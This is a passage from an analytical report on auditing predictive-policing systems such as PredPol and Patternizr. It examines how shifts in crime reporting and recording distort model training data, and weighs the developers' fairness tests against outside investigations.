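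A model that retrains every day adapts slowly to such a change if it uses a long window. If theft in a district halves overnight, a model averaging the last 365 days will still estimate it at about 88% of its old level three months later, so patrols keep going to streets where theft has fallen. The aftershock part of a PredPol-type model reacts faster, but the background rate does not.

Some of the changes later reversed. Police in England and Wales recorded 114,117 thefts from the person, such as pickpocketing, in the year to March 2020 and 49,666 the next year, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) bulletin *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). By the year to June 2026 the figure was 115,891. A model trained only on the lockdown year would have learned from unusually low figures, while one still using 2019 data would have been badly wrong about the national total for a time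 and then roughly right again. The national victim survey could not separate offending from reporting in those years, because interviewers had stopped visiting homes and the ONS has no comparable estimates for the two years to March 2022.

Violence also changed unevenly between places. According to *Criminal Victimization, 2021* (Thompson and Tapp, 2022), it rose from 19.0 to 24.5 incidents per 1,000 people in urban areas of the United States between 2020 and 2021 but did not change in suburban or rural areas. These figures come from a victim survey, so a change in calls to the police cannot explain them.

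The latest British knife-crime figures show a similar split. Recorded offences fell by 6% in the year to June 2026, and hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object, which do not depend on police recording, fell by 8%. ONS figures imply that the forces covering London, the West Midlands and Greater Manchester together recorded about 3,000 fewer offences, which is roughly the whole national fall, while the combined total for all other forces barely changed. A map that applied the average national trend to every force would therefore be wrong almost everywhere.

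### Which victims tell the police

The main American source on reporting is the National Crime Victimization Survey, run by the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS). In a typical year it covers about 240,000 people in 150,000 households. Interviewers ask what crimes people suffered in the past six months and whether the police found out.

According to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), police learned of 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes in 2024. They learned of 22% of violent crimes against victims aged 12 to 17, compared with 58% of those against victims aged 65 or older, so a district with many teenagers is likely to look safer in police data than it is. The figure for violent crime was 51% for Black victims, 48% for both White and Hispanic victims, and 40% for Asian and Pacific Islander victims.

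The percentage of crimes reported varies by type of area for some offences but hardly at all for others. Wang and Thompson pooled four years of interviews to calculate these percentages.

| Offence | Urban | Suburban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and trespassing | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Other theft | 20% | 28% | 31% |
| Robbery | 63% | 49% | 73% |
| Simple assault | 32% | 39% | 46% |

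Burglary is the safest of these crimes for comparing areas because victims report nearly the same share of burglaries everywhere, though that share is less than half. For other theft, a rural area would generate about 50% more reports than a city with the same number of crimes. Reporting rates for simple assault also differ between areas.

Reporting can also change for one group while offending stays level. Among people in households earning less than $25,000, the survey's rate of violence was 39.0 per 1,000 in 2023 and 38.3 in 2024. But the share reported to police rose from 39% to 56%, so the rate of reported violence rose from 15.3 to 21.6 per 1,000. A model trained on police reports would have estimated a 41% increase in violence and directed more patrols to the poorest neighbourhoods. The 41% is rough, since only the change in the share reported was statistically significant.

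Figures for single offences need even more caution. In 2024 the BJS gave half its sample a new questionnaire, so 109,341 people answered the old one. The share of robberies reported to police appeared to rise from 42% to 73% in a year, while the share of rapes and sexual assaults fell from 46% to 24%. At 2.2 robberies per 1,000 people, the robbery figure is based on at most about 240 incidents. Both changes are statistically significant by the usual tests, but victims' reporting habits seldom change that quickly, and chance probably explains much of both changes.

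The new questionnaire has since replaced the old one, so the survey's own recording method has changed. When both were used in 2024, the old version gave a rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people and the new one 28.7. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the gap tends to be larger for crimes that victims often don't report to the police. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, give a rate of 25.7 for 2025. On the new questionnaire alone, that is a 10% fall from 2024, which is within the margin of error. An auditor who compared it with the old questionnaire's 22.5 for 2023 would instead find a 14% rise.

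The BJS will not publish final results for 2025 until 2027, and the preliminary ones omit the share of crimes reported to police. Comparing the survey with police figures gives a rough substitute. Property crime fell by 19% in the survey and by 12.4% in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). If both figures were exact and covered the same crimes, the recording rate would have risen by about 8%. But the survey has a margin of error and police figures include crimes against businesses, so this is weak evidence of a rise at most.

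### Where the survey and the police disagree in England and Wales

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people aged 16 and over about their experiences of crime in the previous year. In the year to March 2026, the police came to know of 36% of the crimes the survey covers, excluding fraud and computer misuse.

The survey and police records diverge most on violence. The survey's estimate of violence fell by 36% in the decade to June 2026. Police records of violence grew considerably after 2015, which the ONS attributes mainly to improved recording. A model trained on ten years of those records would have fitted a rising trend in violence while households were experiencing less of it.

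The survey cannot settle every such disagreement. It leaves out businesses, tourists, care homes and student halls, along with offences that have no specific victim, such as drug possession, so auditors cannot use it to check a model of shoplifting or drug crime. The response rate has also fallen, to 48%, though an ONS review concluded that this had done little harm to the crime estimates. In the American survey, 53% of eligible households took part in 2025, and 78% of the people in those households responded, which gives an overall rate of about 41%. People who distrust officials may avoid interviewers as well as the police, which would make reporting look more common than it is.

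### Why surveys fail for small areas

The greatest weakness of both surveys for an audit is their small sample size. The BJS used three years of data to publish state-level results for the 22 largest U.S. states, and Wang and Thompson needed four years of data just to separate cities from suburbs and rural areas.

If the BJS spread the 240,000 people it surveys evenly over the population, 84 of them would live in a police district with 100,000 residents aged 12 or over. At the 2024 rate, those 84 people would have suffered two violent crimes in a year. If victims reported 40% of violent crimes to police in one district and 50% in another, an auditor would need a sample of about 385 violent crimes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that sample would take about 16,500 interviews per district.

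Wang and Thompson also classify crimes by the victim's home, as the Bogotá survey did, so a suburban commuter robbed downtown counts as suburban.

National surveys can show that reporting differs by offence, age and type of area, and auditors can use them to choose a range of plausible reporting rates for their calculations. But the surveys cannot detect a change specific to one district, such as residents there having stopped calling the police last spring.

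### Whether police violence reduces calls

Researchers have long disputed whether news of a police beating in Milwaukee made residents less likely to report crime. In October 2004, off-duty officers there beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, and the local newspaper published the story the following February. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016), the sociologists Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk studied emergency calls from before and after the story appeared. They estimated that the story led to about 22,200 fewer calls to the police over more than a year, with over half of the drop in Black neighbourhoods.

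They used an interrupted time series, a method that fits one trend before an event and another after it and measures the gap between them. An unusual value near the end of the series can tilt the second trend. In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, published in 2020, Michael Zoorob argued that this had happened. The result depended on the final week of data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same analysis showed no statistically significant effect. Zoorob also plotted the raw counts, which were stable in the weeks around publication, and found no drop when he used methods that relied only on those weeks.

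Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk defended their conclusion in a reply in the same journal. But a finding that depends so heavily on one week is weak evidence for a lasting drop in calls, particularly when the raw counts show no break at the time of the event.

In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, the economist Desmond Ang and colleagues studied emergency calls in eight American cities before and after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. They compared the calls with gunshots detected by ShotSpotter sensors, which register shots whether or not anyone phones and so measure crime independently of reporting. Both the number of calls and the number of calls per gunshot fell sharply after the murder. The drop lasted for months and occurred in both White and non-White neighbourhoods.

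The ratio of calls to gunshots is a flawed measure of willingness to call, because most emergency calls are not about gunfire. If shootings increase while people keep phoning about burglaries and car crashes as before, the ratio will fall even though nobody has become less willing to call. The fall in the number of calls is better evidence. Lockdowns are a less likely explanation for that fall because they had begun two months earlier, but protests and curfews changed daily life in the same weeks.

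The national survey does not show a lasting collapse in reporting. Thompson and Tapp found that the share of violent crimes reported to the police rose from 40% in 2020 to 46% in 2021. A yearly national average could easily fail to show a few months of low reporting in eight cities, so the two findings are compatible.

It seems likely, then, that police violence can reduce calls for a time, though not always, and not always in Black neighbourhoods. Where calls do fall, a burglary model would treat the drop as a fall in burglary and direct patrols elsewhere. A drug model, which is trained mostly on offences that officers find themselves, would keep sending patrols, so residents could get less help but be searched just as often.

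### What officers leave out of the records

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS, formerly HMIC) checks whether police in England and Wales record the crimes reported to them. Inspectors take a sample of reports from the public, decide which ones the rules required the police to record as crimes, and count how many of those the police recorded. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* explains that the inspectorate did this in separate crime-data integrity inspections from 2016 to 2020 and now does it in its regular inspections of each force.

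The police recorded 80.5% of the crimes reported to them in 2014 and 94.8% in 2025, according to HMICFRS's *Improvements made in how forces are recording crime*. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* reports that the first inspection found the largest gaps in serious offences, with 33% of reported violence and 26% of reported sexual offences unrecorded. A force that went from missing 33% of reported violence to recording all of it would show 49% more violence with no additional victims.

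Forces also recorded different shares of crime to begin with. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, lists counts from an early audit in which Hampshire had recorded 67 of 112 crimes (60%), Merseyside 88 of 134 and Greater Manchester 265 of 388. If Hampshire has since reached the national rate of 94.8%, better recording alone would have raised its crime figures by 58%, compared with 18% for a force that began at the 2014 average. In a model trained on data from both, crime would appear to have grown much faster in Hampshire. The samples are too small to rank the forces, though. Hampshire's rate is uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction.

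Better recording explains only part of the national increase in police-recorded crime. Excluding fraud and computer misuse, police recorded 3.6 million crimes in the year to March 2015 and 5.2 million in the year to March 2026, a rise of 44%. The improvement in recording that inspectors measured would account for a rise of 18%. For sexual offences, the ONS also points to new offences in law and more victims coming forward. For stalking and harassment, it also points to changes in the counting rules.

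Improvements like these make the data more accurate, so a retrained model may become fairer even as its map changes. The risk is greatest when some stations have improved and others have not. The inspectorate's national figures don't show these differences between stations, and they cover only crimes that were reported to the police. If 36% of offences are reported and officers record 94.8% of those, about 34% of offences end up in police data.

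### When the rules or the system change

In April 2025 the Home Office clarified its counting rules for thefts in shops. If a thief uses or threatens violence against anyone while stealing or to get away, the police should record a robbery of business property. Some forces had evidently been recording such cases as other offences, including shoplifting. In the year to June 2026, business robberies rose by 67% to 31,089, while robberies of personal property fell by 7%. Overall robbery rose by 10%.

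A model that predicts all robbery as a single category would forecast an increase and send patrols towards shopping streets and away from places where people were being mugged. The effect will also become harder to notice. Business robbery rose 91% in the year to March 2026, but the annual rise was 67% three months later, probably because the comparison year had begun to include months under the clarified rule. By 2027 the jump will have dropped out of the annual comparison, but the higher level will remain in the training data.

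Other changes are purely clerical. Chicago's database contains both "Criminal Sexual Assault" and "Crim Sexual Assault", and in recent years one label has largely replaced the other. Software that searches for only one label would show the offence disappearing or suddenly appearing. In Britain, 41 forces had switched by March 2026 to a national tool for identifying which offences involved a knife. A knife-crime model trained on a force's old and new labels could register a change in crime on the day of the switch, even if only the labelling had changed.

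Sometimes the supply of data stops altogether. When Report Fraud replaced Britain's old fraud-reporting system in December 2025, the police suspended their supply of fraud figures, and the ONS published a bulletin without them. When the figures returned, reports from one banking body had risen by 79%, mainly because more of its members were taking part. A crime-analysis model that links frauds would have more data from participating banks' customers than from other banks' customers.

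The largest loss of coverage came in the United States. In January 2021 the FBI stopped accepting crime totals in its old summary format and required a detailed record of each incident. Many police departments were not ready. The agencies that supplied data for 2021 covered only about 65% of the population, and the New York City and Los Angeles police were among those missing. The FBI accepted the old format again for 2022. Coverage has since recovered, reaching 96.2% in 2025.

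Treating missing reports as zeros would have made crime appear to fall to zero in the country's two largest cities in a model's training data. Dropping the places with missing reports would have changed the mix of places, populations and crimes in the data. A model trained on a city's own database would not have had this problem, because the crimes were still on file locally.

Under the old system, an agency generally counted only the most serious offence in an incident, so a burglary in which the burglar badly injured the householder appeared as an aggravated assault. The new format also counts the burglary. If a model were trained on national figures from both periods, the later data would include some burglaries that the old system would have counted only as other crimes.

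### Looking for odd records without a survey

Most districts have no usable survey and no inspection of their own. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, published in November 2026, describes a way to look for unusual reporting using only crime records. Its measure, Neighbor Profile Divergence (NPD), flags areas whose records differ from those of similar areas.

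The researchers tested it on 1,862,927 records from Mexico City's prosecutors, with report dates from 2016 to January 2025. They divided the city into hexagons and discarded those with fewer than 30 records, which left 1,058 areas. Each area has a profile of 76 numbers describing features such as the hours and days on which crimes occur, the mix of offences, the delay before people report them and the long-term trend.

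To decide which areas are similar, the researchers trained a neural network to turn each area's records into a short code, with neighbouring areas getting similar codes and distant ones different codes. They then found the 32 areas with the closest codes. These peers are mostly not neighbours, and their median distance is 10.7 kilometres. The score compares the area's profile $\mathbf{p}$ with the weighted average of its peers' profiles, $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$:

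$$\text{NPD} = 1 - \mathbf{p} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{p}}$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Each profile is first scaled to length 1, so an area scores 0 if all its peers have the same profile as it does. For example, if a profile has only two entries, crimes by day and crimes by night, an area with 80% of its crimes by day has the scaled profile (0.97, 0.24). If its peers all have an even split, (0.71, 0.71), the area scores 0.14.

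The formula can give an area a high score even when it matches its peers' average mix, because the peers differ from one another. If an area's crime is split evenly between day and night, but half its peers have only daytime crime and half have only night-time crime, the peers' average is also (0.5, 0.5). The area still scores 0.29, twice the first area's score.

In Mexico City, the researchers marked the top 5% of scores, 53 areas, for further investigation. Of these, 45 stayed in the top 5% when the researchers varied the number of peers between 10 and 45. The five highest-scoring areas all had fewer recorded crimes than expected from their peers. One in Miguel Hidalgo had 36, compared with the 80 expected.

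Unusual records in one area can look like under-reporting, but the researchers say they cannot prove it, because the study had no independent count of unreported crime. Land use, policing practices, administrative boundaries or a real difference in crime could also make an area's records unusual. And if similar areas all under-report in the same way, their profiles will match and none will stand out. Only outside evidence, such as a victim survey, could show which explanation is right.

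The scores of the top five areas also call for caution because these areas had only 32 to 45 records each, just above the cut-off of 30, while the average area had about 1,760. When 36 records are spread over 24 hours and many types of crime, the profile will be irregular by chance. Proportions based on so few records are unreliable, which weakens the researchers' argument that NPD, because it compares proportions, does not simply detect low counts. Recalculating the scores on random subsets of the records would test for this problem, unlike changing the number of peers.

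NPD is also poorly suited to detecting the simplest kind of recording shift. If victims in an area start reporting half as many crimes of every type and at every hour, the number of records falls, but NPD leaves that number out. The share of records in each hour, day and offence category stays the same. The fall would appear in the profile's long-term trend, but that trend is only a small part of what the score compares.

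## Field trials and developers' first fairness assessments

The simulations relied on guesses about how often officers find crime. The developers of PredPol and Patternizr instead tested their own systems for racial bias on real police data, and both teams reported no evidence of it. Each result is informative, but concluding that the system is fair requires several further assumptions.

### Algorithm days and analyst days in Los Angeles

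Mohler and colleagues designed the Los Angeles trial to test whether PredPol's model could predict and reduce crime. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) later examined arrest records from the same days. They knew of no earlier field test of a patrol algorithm for bias. They disclosed that Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company, so both had a stake in the answer.

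The trial took place in three LAPD divisions (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the model and a police analyst separately mapped 20 boxes at high risk of burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. The division's officers received one of the two maps, chosen at random. They knew that the boxes marked high-risk places, but not who or what had chosen them. After discarding days when the analyst was away, the researchers had 249 days with the model's map and 261 with the analyst's.

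They compared arrests for all offences, not only the three that the maps targeted. North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days than analyst days, so they scaled up its arrests to match. Adding up the three divisions gives these totals:

| Arrests | Analyst days | Algorithm days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions, Black | 2,245 | 2,164 | −4% |
| Whole divisions, Latino | 2,470 | 2,447 | −1% |
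| Whole divisions, White | 755 | 714 | −5% |
| Inside the boxes, Black | 82 | 182 | +122% |
| Inside the boxes, Latino | 67 | 112 | +67% |
| Inside the boxes, White | 20 | 32 | +60% |

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the racial mix of arrests depended on the map. They compared the two kinds of day within each division before combining the results, so that Southwest, where most of the people arrested were Black, would not distort the rest. They found no significant difference, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). A p-value of 0.40 means that if the map made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in 40% of such trials.

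Total arrests in each division did not change significantly, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 to 326. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as much recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar on both kinds of day in North Hollywood and Southwest. In Foothill the rate fell from 14.9% to 8.5%, which could mean lighter enforcement or more victims whose cases went unsolved.

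### From equal arrest shares to a fair system

Anyone who concludes from these results that PredPol is fair has to accept five premises.

1. The racial mix of arrests captures the harm that matters (outcome measured).
2. The test would have detected any difference large enough to matter (outcome measured).
3. The analysts' maps were fair (comparison chosen).
4. What happened over a few months would also happen over years (period tested).
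5. Crime, reporting and recording would stay much as they were during the trial (stability of the data).

The racial mix of arrests can stay the same even when one group accounts for most of an increase. On algorithm days, police made 100 more arrests of Black people inside the boxes, 45 more of Latino people and 12 more of White people. Since arrests across the divisions did not rise, the algorithm seems to have moved arrests rather than added them. This is more reassuring for the divisions as a whole than for people who live near the boxes. The paper does not break the arrests down by offence, so the extra ones could be of burglars caught in the act or of people whom officers found with drugs while looking for burglars.

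Only 1.6% of the LAPD's roughly 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public are arrests. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that stops and searches could have increased undetected, but think this improbable because a smaller share of stops would then have to end in arrest. An increase is less improbable than they suggest, because officers who stopped more people on weaker grounds would be expected to arrest a smaller share of them.

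The whole-division test was also unlikely to detect a bias that arose in the boxes, where police made only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days. Even if all 157 extra arrests in the boxes had been of Black people, the Black share of all arrests on algorithm days would have been 41.7%, compared with 41.0% on analyst days, a difference well within the margin of error.

The test inside the boxes covered the right area but included few arrests. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests in the boxes was 70% on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days, but the small sample is compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. A very large shift is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out much smaller ones that an auditor would want to know about.

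The trial was also short, lasting 172 days in Foothill, 167 in North Hollywood and 239 in Southwest, so no division was tested for a full year. The model learned from the latest 365 days of records, and even on the last day in Foothill, more than half of those days were from before the trial.

A longer trial of the same design would still have missed a feedback loop, because the algorithm and the analysts used the same police records. If the algorithm's patrols produced extra records in one neighbourhood on Monday, the analyst who drew Tuesday's map could see them too. Any skew that built up this way would affect both maps and largely cancel out in the comparison. Semsar and colleagues also point out that the trial did not examine where police concentrate after long use of the model.

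Brantingham and colleagues limit their result to a model that uses only the time and place of a few crime types that victims usually report. They see some reason for optimism about other cities that use the same method and data, and for pessimism about models that use arrests or offences that police pursue at their own discretion. These limits concern the software's design, but the records can change while the design stays the same, for example if residents of one district stop reporting burglaries.

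### Whether analysts are the right comparison

The developers have a good case for comparing the algorithm with existing practice. Police will patrol somewhere whether or not they buy software, so a department has to choose between the algorithm's map and an analyst's. Earlier criticism of predictive policing relied on what Brantingham and colleagues call hypothetical scenarios and thought experiments, whereas the trial measured arrests by real officers. Random assignment also rules out most other explanations for a difference in arrests, because over many days each map is used on a similar mix of weekends, bad weather and short-staffed shifts in the same neighbourhoods. The trial is probably the best test available for a police chief who wants to know whether replacing the analyst's map will change whom officers arrest next month.

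Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can show only whether the algorithm changed the arrests, not whether the arrests themselves are systematically biased. If analysts send officers disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods and the algorithm does the same, the trial will find no difference. This limitation matters in practice because ordinary hot-spot maps also produced disparities in Semsar and colleagues' simulations of Baltimore.

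The comparison also does not measure a possible harm that the developers mention. An officer who knows that a street is a predicted crime location may be quicker to suspect the people on it. Officers in the trial received a map of supposedly high-risk boxes every day, so any such suspicion would have occurred on both kinds of day. To measure this effect, the LAPD would have needed a third group of days on which officers received no map.

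The developers also ask whether police would be negligent if they had an accurate forecast and ignored it for fear of bias. The answer depends on how much crime the forecast prevents. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Only the 7.4% fall was statistically significant. The difference between the two falls was not, and the developers concede that their estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more, so a department that stayed with its analysts would not have been ignoring a proven benefit.

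A later audit could reuse the design if the department kept drawing both maps and used the analyst's map on a few randomly chosen days each month. Once analysts stop making maps, the comparison can't be made. Testing whether a feedback loop has formed would take a different trial that gave whole districts separate systems and training records for years, and it would need more than three divisions.

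### What Patternizr could not see

Chohlas-Wood and Levine withheld sensitive information from Patternizr and then checked its output, but did not run a field trial. Its models use suspects' height and weight, the distance between the crimes and the words in the complaint, but not suspects' race or gender, or whether two crimes took place in the same precinct. The developers located crimes within the city using squares more than nine miles wide, about 11 of which cover New York, so that the models could not easily learn to treat particular neighbourhoods differently.

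Race can still enter through the text. Griffard (2019), in *A Bias-Free Predictive Policing Tool?*, gives the example of a complaint that describes a suspect's "dark complexion". Race can also enter less obviously through location, because Patternizr uses values from a heat map of past crime at each complaint's location. In a segregated city, such a map will partly reflect where people of different races live, and Rashida Richardson warned at the National Academies workshop that most data about places can act as a proxy for race.

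Withholding race is therefore not enough, which makes the check that Patternizr's developers ran at launch important. They found that no race appeared more often in high-scoring pairs than in random ones. They also compared the high-scoring pairs with patterns that investigators had already identified, and concluded that the tool was "fair".

The comparison with random pairs could pass a model that matches suspects by race. Suppose 60% of complaints describe a Black suspect and 6% a White one. If we pair complaints at random, 84% of pairs will include at least one Black suspect and 12% at least one White suspect. If a model only pairs suspects of the same race, 60% of its pairs will include a Black suspect and 6% a White one. Both figures are lower than in random pairs, so the model passes. This assumes that the developers counted a pair if either complaint described a suspect of the race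 in question, as their wording suggests. Counting pairs in which both suspects have the same race would detect the matching.

The developers also examined only pairs of complaints that scored above 0.5, whereas the software shows analysts the most similar complaints, ten at a time, however low the scores are. On 150 past patterns of each crime type, the models put every related complaint at the top of the list in 26% to 37% of cases, and had at least one correct match in the top ten in 76% to 82%. The paper reports these figures separately for burglary, robbery and grand larceny, but not by suspects' race. A wrong link can lead detectives to investigate someone for a crime that somebody else committed, so an audit should check which groups these errors affect.

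### Griffard's critique and the human check

Griffard, a lawyer, analyses the developers' published account of Patternizr. Her article does not test Patternizr against other models, although Semsar and colleagues describe it as an empirical comparison. It can therefore show where bias might enter, but not how much there is.

Griffard's main objection is to the training data. The developers did not publish the racial make-up of the complaints. She thinks Black and Latino men are probably over-represented because of biased policing and reporting, which would make them more likely to turn up as suggested matches. The developers' test cannot rule this out, because its random pairs would share any such skew.

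She also questions the safeguard that Chohlas-Wood and Levine consider most important, human review of every suggested link before police act on it. Analysts may trust a computer's suggestion too readily and then look for facts that confirm it. Because the software does not use race, an analyst may treat a match on race as strong extra evidence.

The made-up percentages above show why this could harm one group more. If the first complaint describes a White suspect, only 6% of unrelated complaints will match by chance, compared with 60% if it describes a Black suspect. A match is therefore stronger evidence in the first case. An analyst who finds both matches equally convincing will wrongly link more crimes to Black suspects, even if the software treats everyone alike. An analyst can also reject a bad suggestion, so human review can still be useful. But the developers' racial test covered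 only the software's scores, not what analysts did with them.

The step from Patternizr's clean result to a fair system thus has these premises:

| Premise | What it concerns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| If no race is more common in high-scoring pairs than in random pairs, the software treats no group worse | Outcome measured | The test did not count wrong links by race and could miss matching by race |
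| Analysts add no bias when they choose from the list | Outcome measured | The test did not cover their choices |
| Random pairs of NYPD complaints are a fair standard | Comparison chosen | Biased reporting or recording affects both sets of pairs |
| One early test still holds years later | Period tested | The NYPD has used Patternizr since December 2016 |
| New complaints resemble the old ones | Stability of the data | Reporting changes, while the training patterns end in 2015 |

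The last premise can fail even if nobody changes the software. When victims in one area begin to report more robberies, their descriptions of suspects make up a larger share of the pool that Patternizr searches. People who fit those descriptions will then appear in more lists.

### No published re-tests

No repeat of either test seems to have been published. Semsar and colleagues mention no second comparison of algorithm days with analyst days in Los Angeles in their review of earlier fairness studies. The LAPD dropped PredPol in 2020. Outsiders later analysed PredPol's predictions, but without random assignment.

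Griffard found no sign in 2019 that anyone outside the NYPD had assessed Patternizr, and no later retest for racial bias appears to be public. The city's register of algorithmic tools, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026), mentions no fairness test in its Patternizr entry. The NYPD's *Data Analysis Tools* (2026), a policy that does not name Patternizr, states that the department's data analysis tools have no disparate impact. In support, it lists safeguards such as human review but reports no measurements.

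The NYPD may have run tests that it has not published. *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York*, a Vital City article by one of Patternizr's developers, calls for rigorous evaluation of new police technology before permanent adoption and says it is hard to know whether the department does any. The department could repeat the Patternizr test without a new trial because it already has the complaints, the scores and the suspect descriptions. According to the same register, New York's child-welfare agency retrained a risk model in 2025, partly because changes in policy and practice had made its data drift.

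## Inspections and outside analyses of deployed systems

Since the developers have published no repeat tests, most evidence about policing models after launch comes from outsiders. Journalists have analysed the predictions and crime reports they could obtain. Public inspectors have read internal documents and, in one case, the source code.

### PredPol's predictions for 38 agencies

In January 2021, journalists followed a link on the LAPD's website to an unprotected server that held 7.4 million PredPol predictions for dozens of police departments. The Markup's *Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (2021), a joint investigation with Gizmodo, analyses 5.9 million of them, made for 38 American agencies over nearly three years. The journalists left out agencies with less than six months of predictions and any predictions from outside an agency's contract dates, then compared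 the number of predictions in each neighbourhood with census data on its residents.

Neighbourhoods with fewer White residents and lower incomes tended to get more predictions. Many whiter, richer areas went years without one, while a few neighbourhoods got more than 11,000. In Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made about 2,900 predictions in 29 months for a low-income housing complex, compared with 154 for a mostly White area four miles away. These are totals for the whole period, so they don't show whether the disparity grew or shrank.

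The company, by then renamed Geolitica, did not dispute that the predictions were genuine. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data erroneous because the files for at least 20 departments included predictions made after their contracts had ended, but the journalists had already removed those predictions. His more substantial reply was that the software followed reported crime and so helped police protect the neighbourhoods most at risk.

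The Markup and MacDonald could both be right, because they used different benchmarks. The Markup compared PredPol's predictions with who lived in the targeted areas, while MacDonald compared them with recorded crime, which the forecasts are designed to follow.

The Markup cited national surveys in which White and wealthier victims of violence were less likely to call the police. In the 2024 survey, however, the gap between Black and White victims would produce only about 6% more reports for the same amount of crime. That difference probably can't explain a gap as large as Elgin's, although PredPol can turn small differences in records into larger ones in predictions because it picks only the highest-scoring boxes.

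PredPol's founders already knew that their algorithm could produce such disparities. According to The Markup, they calculated in a 2018 paper that it would have targeted Black and Latino residents of Indianapolis up to 400% more than White residents. This is consistent with the Los Angeles trial, which compared the algorithm only with analysts. The founders also designed a version that spread its predictions more evenly, but those predictions matched later crime reports less well. MacDonald said the company had not adopted this version because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

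Some departments had also changed what the software predicted. The company advised against forecasting drug crimes, but four agencies did so, and three used the software to predict sexual assaults. MacDonald said that departments could add such crimes later. A fairness check of the recommended settings would not have covered the settings these agencies used, so an auditor has to check each department's settings in every audit.

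### Three explanations for the same predictions

The leaked predictions cannot show why one neighbourhood received more of them than another. Suppose police record 60 offences in one neighbourhood and 20 in another with the same population. A model that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded offences sends 75% of patrols to the first. At least three situations would produce these records.

| Explanation | Offences committed | How they entered the records | Police-to-crime ratio, true crime |
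|---|---|---|---|
| More crime | 120 and 40 | Victims reported half in both | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| More reporting | 80 and 80 | Victims reported 75% and 25% | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| More patrols | 100 and 100 | Victims reported 20 in both, and officers discovered 40 more in the first | 1.5 and 0.5 |

The Markup would have found the same disparity in all three cases, and MacDonald could have given the same reply. Only the third case involves a feedback loop, which an auditor could rule out with a database that separates reported from discovered incidents. Telling the first two cases apart would require an independent measure of crime.

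Arrest records are similarly ambiguous. The Markup obtained more than 270,000 arrest records from 11 cities and found that places with many predictions tended to have high arrest rates. The software may have sent officers there, or it may have learned from records of places where officers already spent time. In Elgin, the deputy police chief said officers were at the housing complex because of other programmes. The Los Angeles trial could separate these explanations because it used random assignment.

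### The accuracy check in Plainfield

To test PredPol's accuracy, journalists also needed to know where officers had gone. If police patrol a box and nothing happens there, the prediction may have been wrong, or the patrol may have prevented the crime. Only one of the 38 departments, in Plainfield, New Jersey, provided more than one day of patrol data.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) covers 23,760 predictions for Plainfield from February to December 2018. The journalists excluded 129 predictions whose locations officers had visited. For each of the rest, they checked whether the police later received a report of the predicted type of crime at that location during the predicted shift. Fewer than 100 of these 23,631 predictions (less than 0.5%) were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.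 Including the visited locations made little difference to the results.

These rates are low, but predicting a crime in one block during one shift is very hard. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for roughly 670 of PredPol's boxes. If one burglary occurred per shift, a randomly chosen box would be right about 0.15% of the time. Whether PredPol did better than chance therefore depends on how often each type of crime occurred. Many false alarms were also unavoidable, since the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day. A fairer test would compare the software's boxes with an analyst's, as the Los Angeles trial did.

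The low success rate still matters for fairness. When more than 99% of predictions are false alarms, the false alarms fall in almost the same places as the predictions, so any group overrepresented in the predicted areas is also overrepresented where the software wrongly predicted a crime.

How much harm this did depends on whether officers followed the predictions. Plainfield's police said they never used them to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. On the company's website, a former sergeant had claimed to train more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. But a captain said the department hardly used the software, if at all, and had dropped it. If the captain is right, PredPol can't have created a feedback loop in Plainfield, however skewed its predictions were. The company did not respond to The Markup's findings.

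### The reviews in Los Angeles and Chicago

Public inspectors can demand records that journalists rarely get, but the records they need may not exist. In March 2019, more than seven years after the PredPol trial began, the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission reviewed the LAPD's data-driven programmes. The inspector general found too little data to tell whether PredPol had helped reduce crime, concluded that the programmes needed better oversight, and criticised the inconsistent selection of people for LASER, the person-focused programme.

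LASER's scoring had a feedback loop because each recent police contact added a point to a person's total. Officers who kept stopping someone could therefore move that person up the list without finding new evidence of a crime.

MacDonald, who was not troubled by the finding on PredPol, told the Los Angeles Times that it was virtually impossible to attribute a rise or fall in crime to one thing (repeated in The Next Web, 2019). That is true if a department only starts using the software and watches crime totals, but PredPol's founders had estimated the software's effect in their randomised trial.

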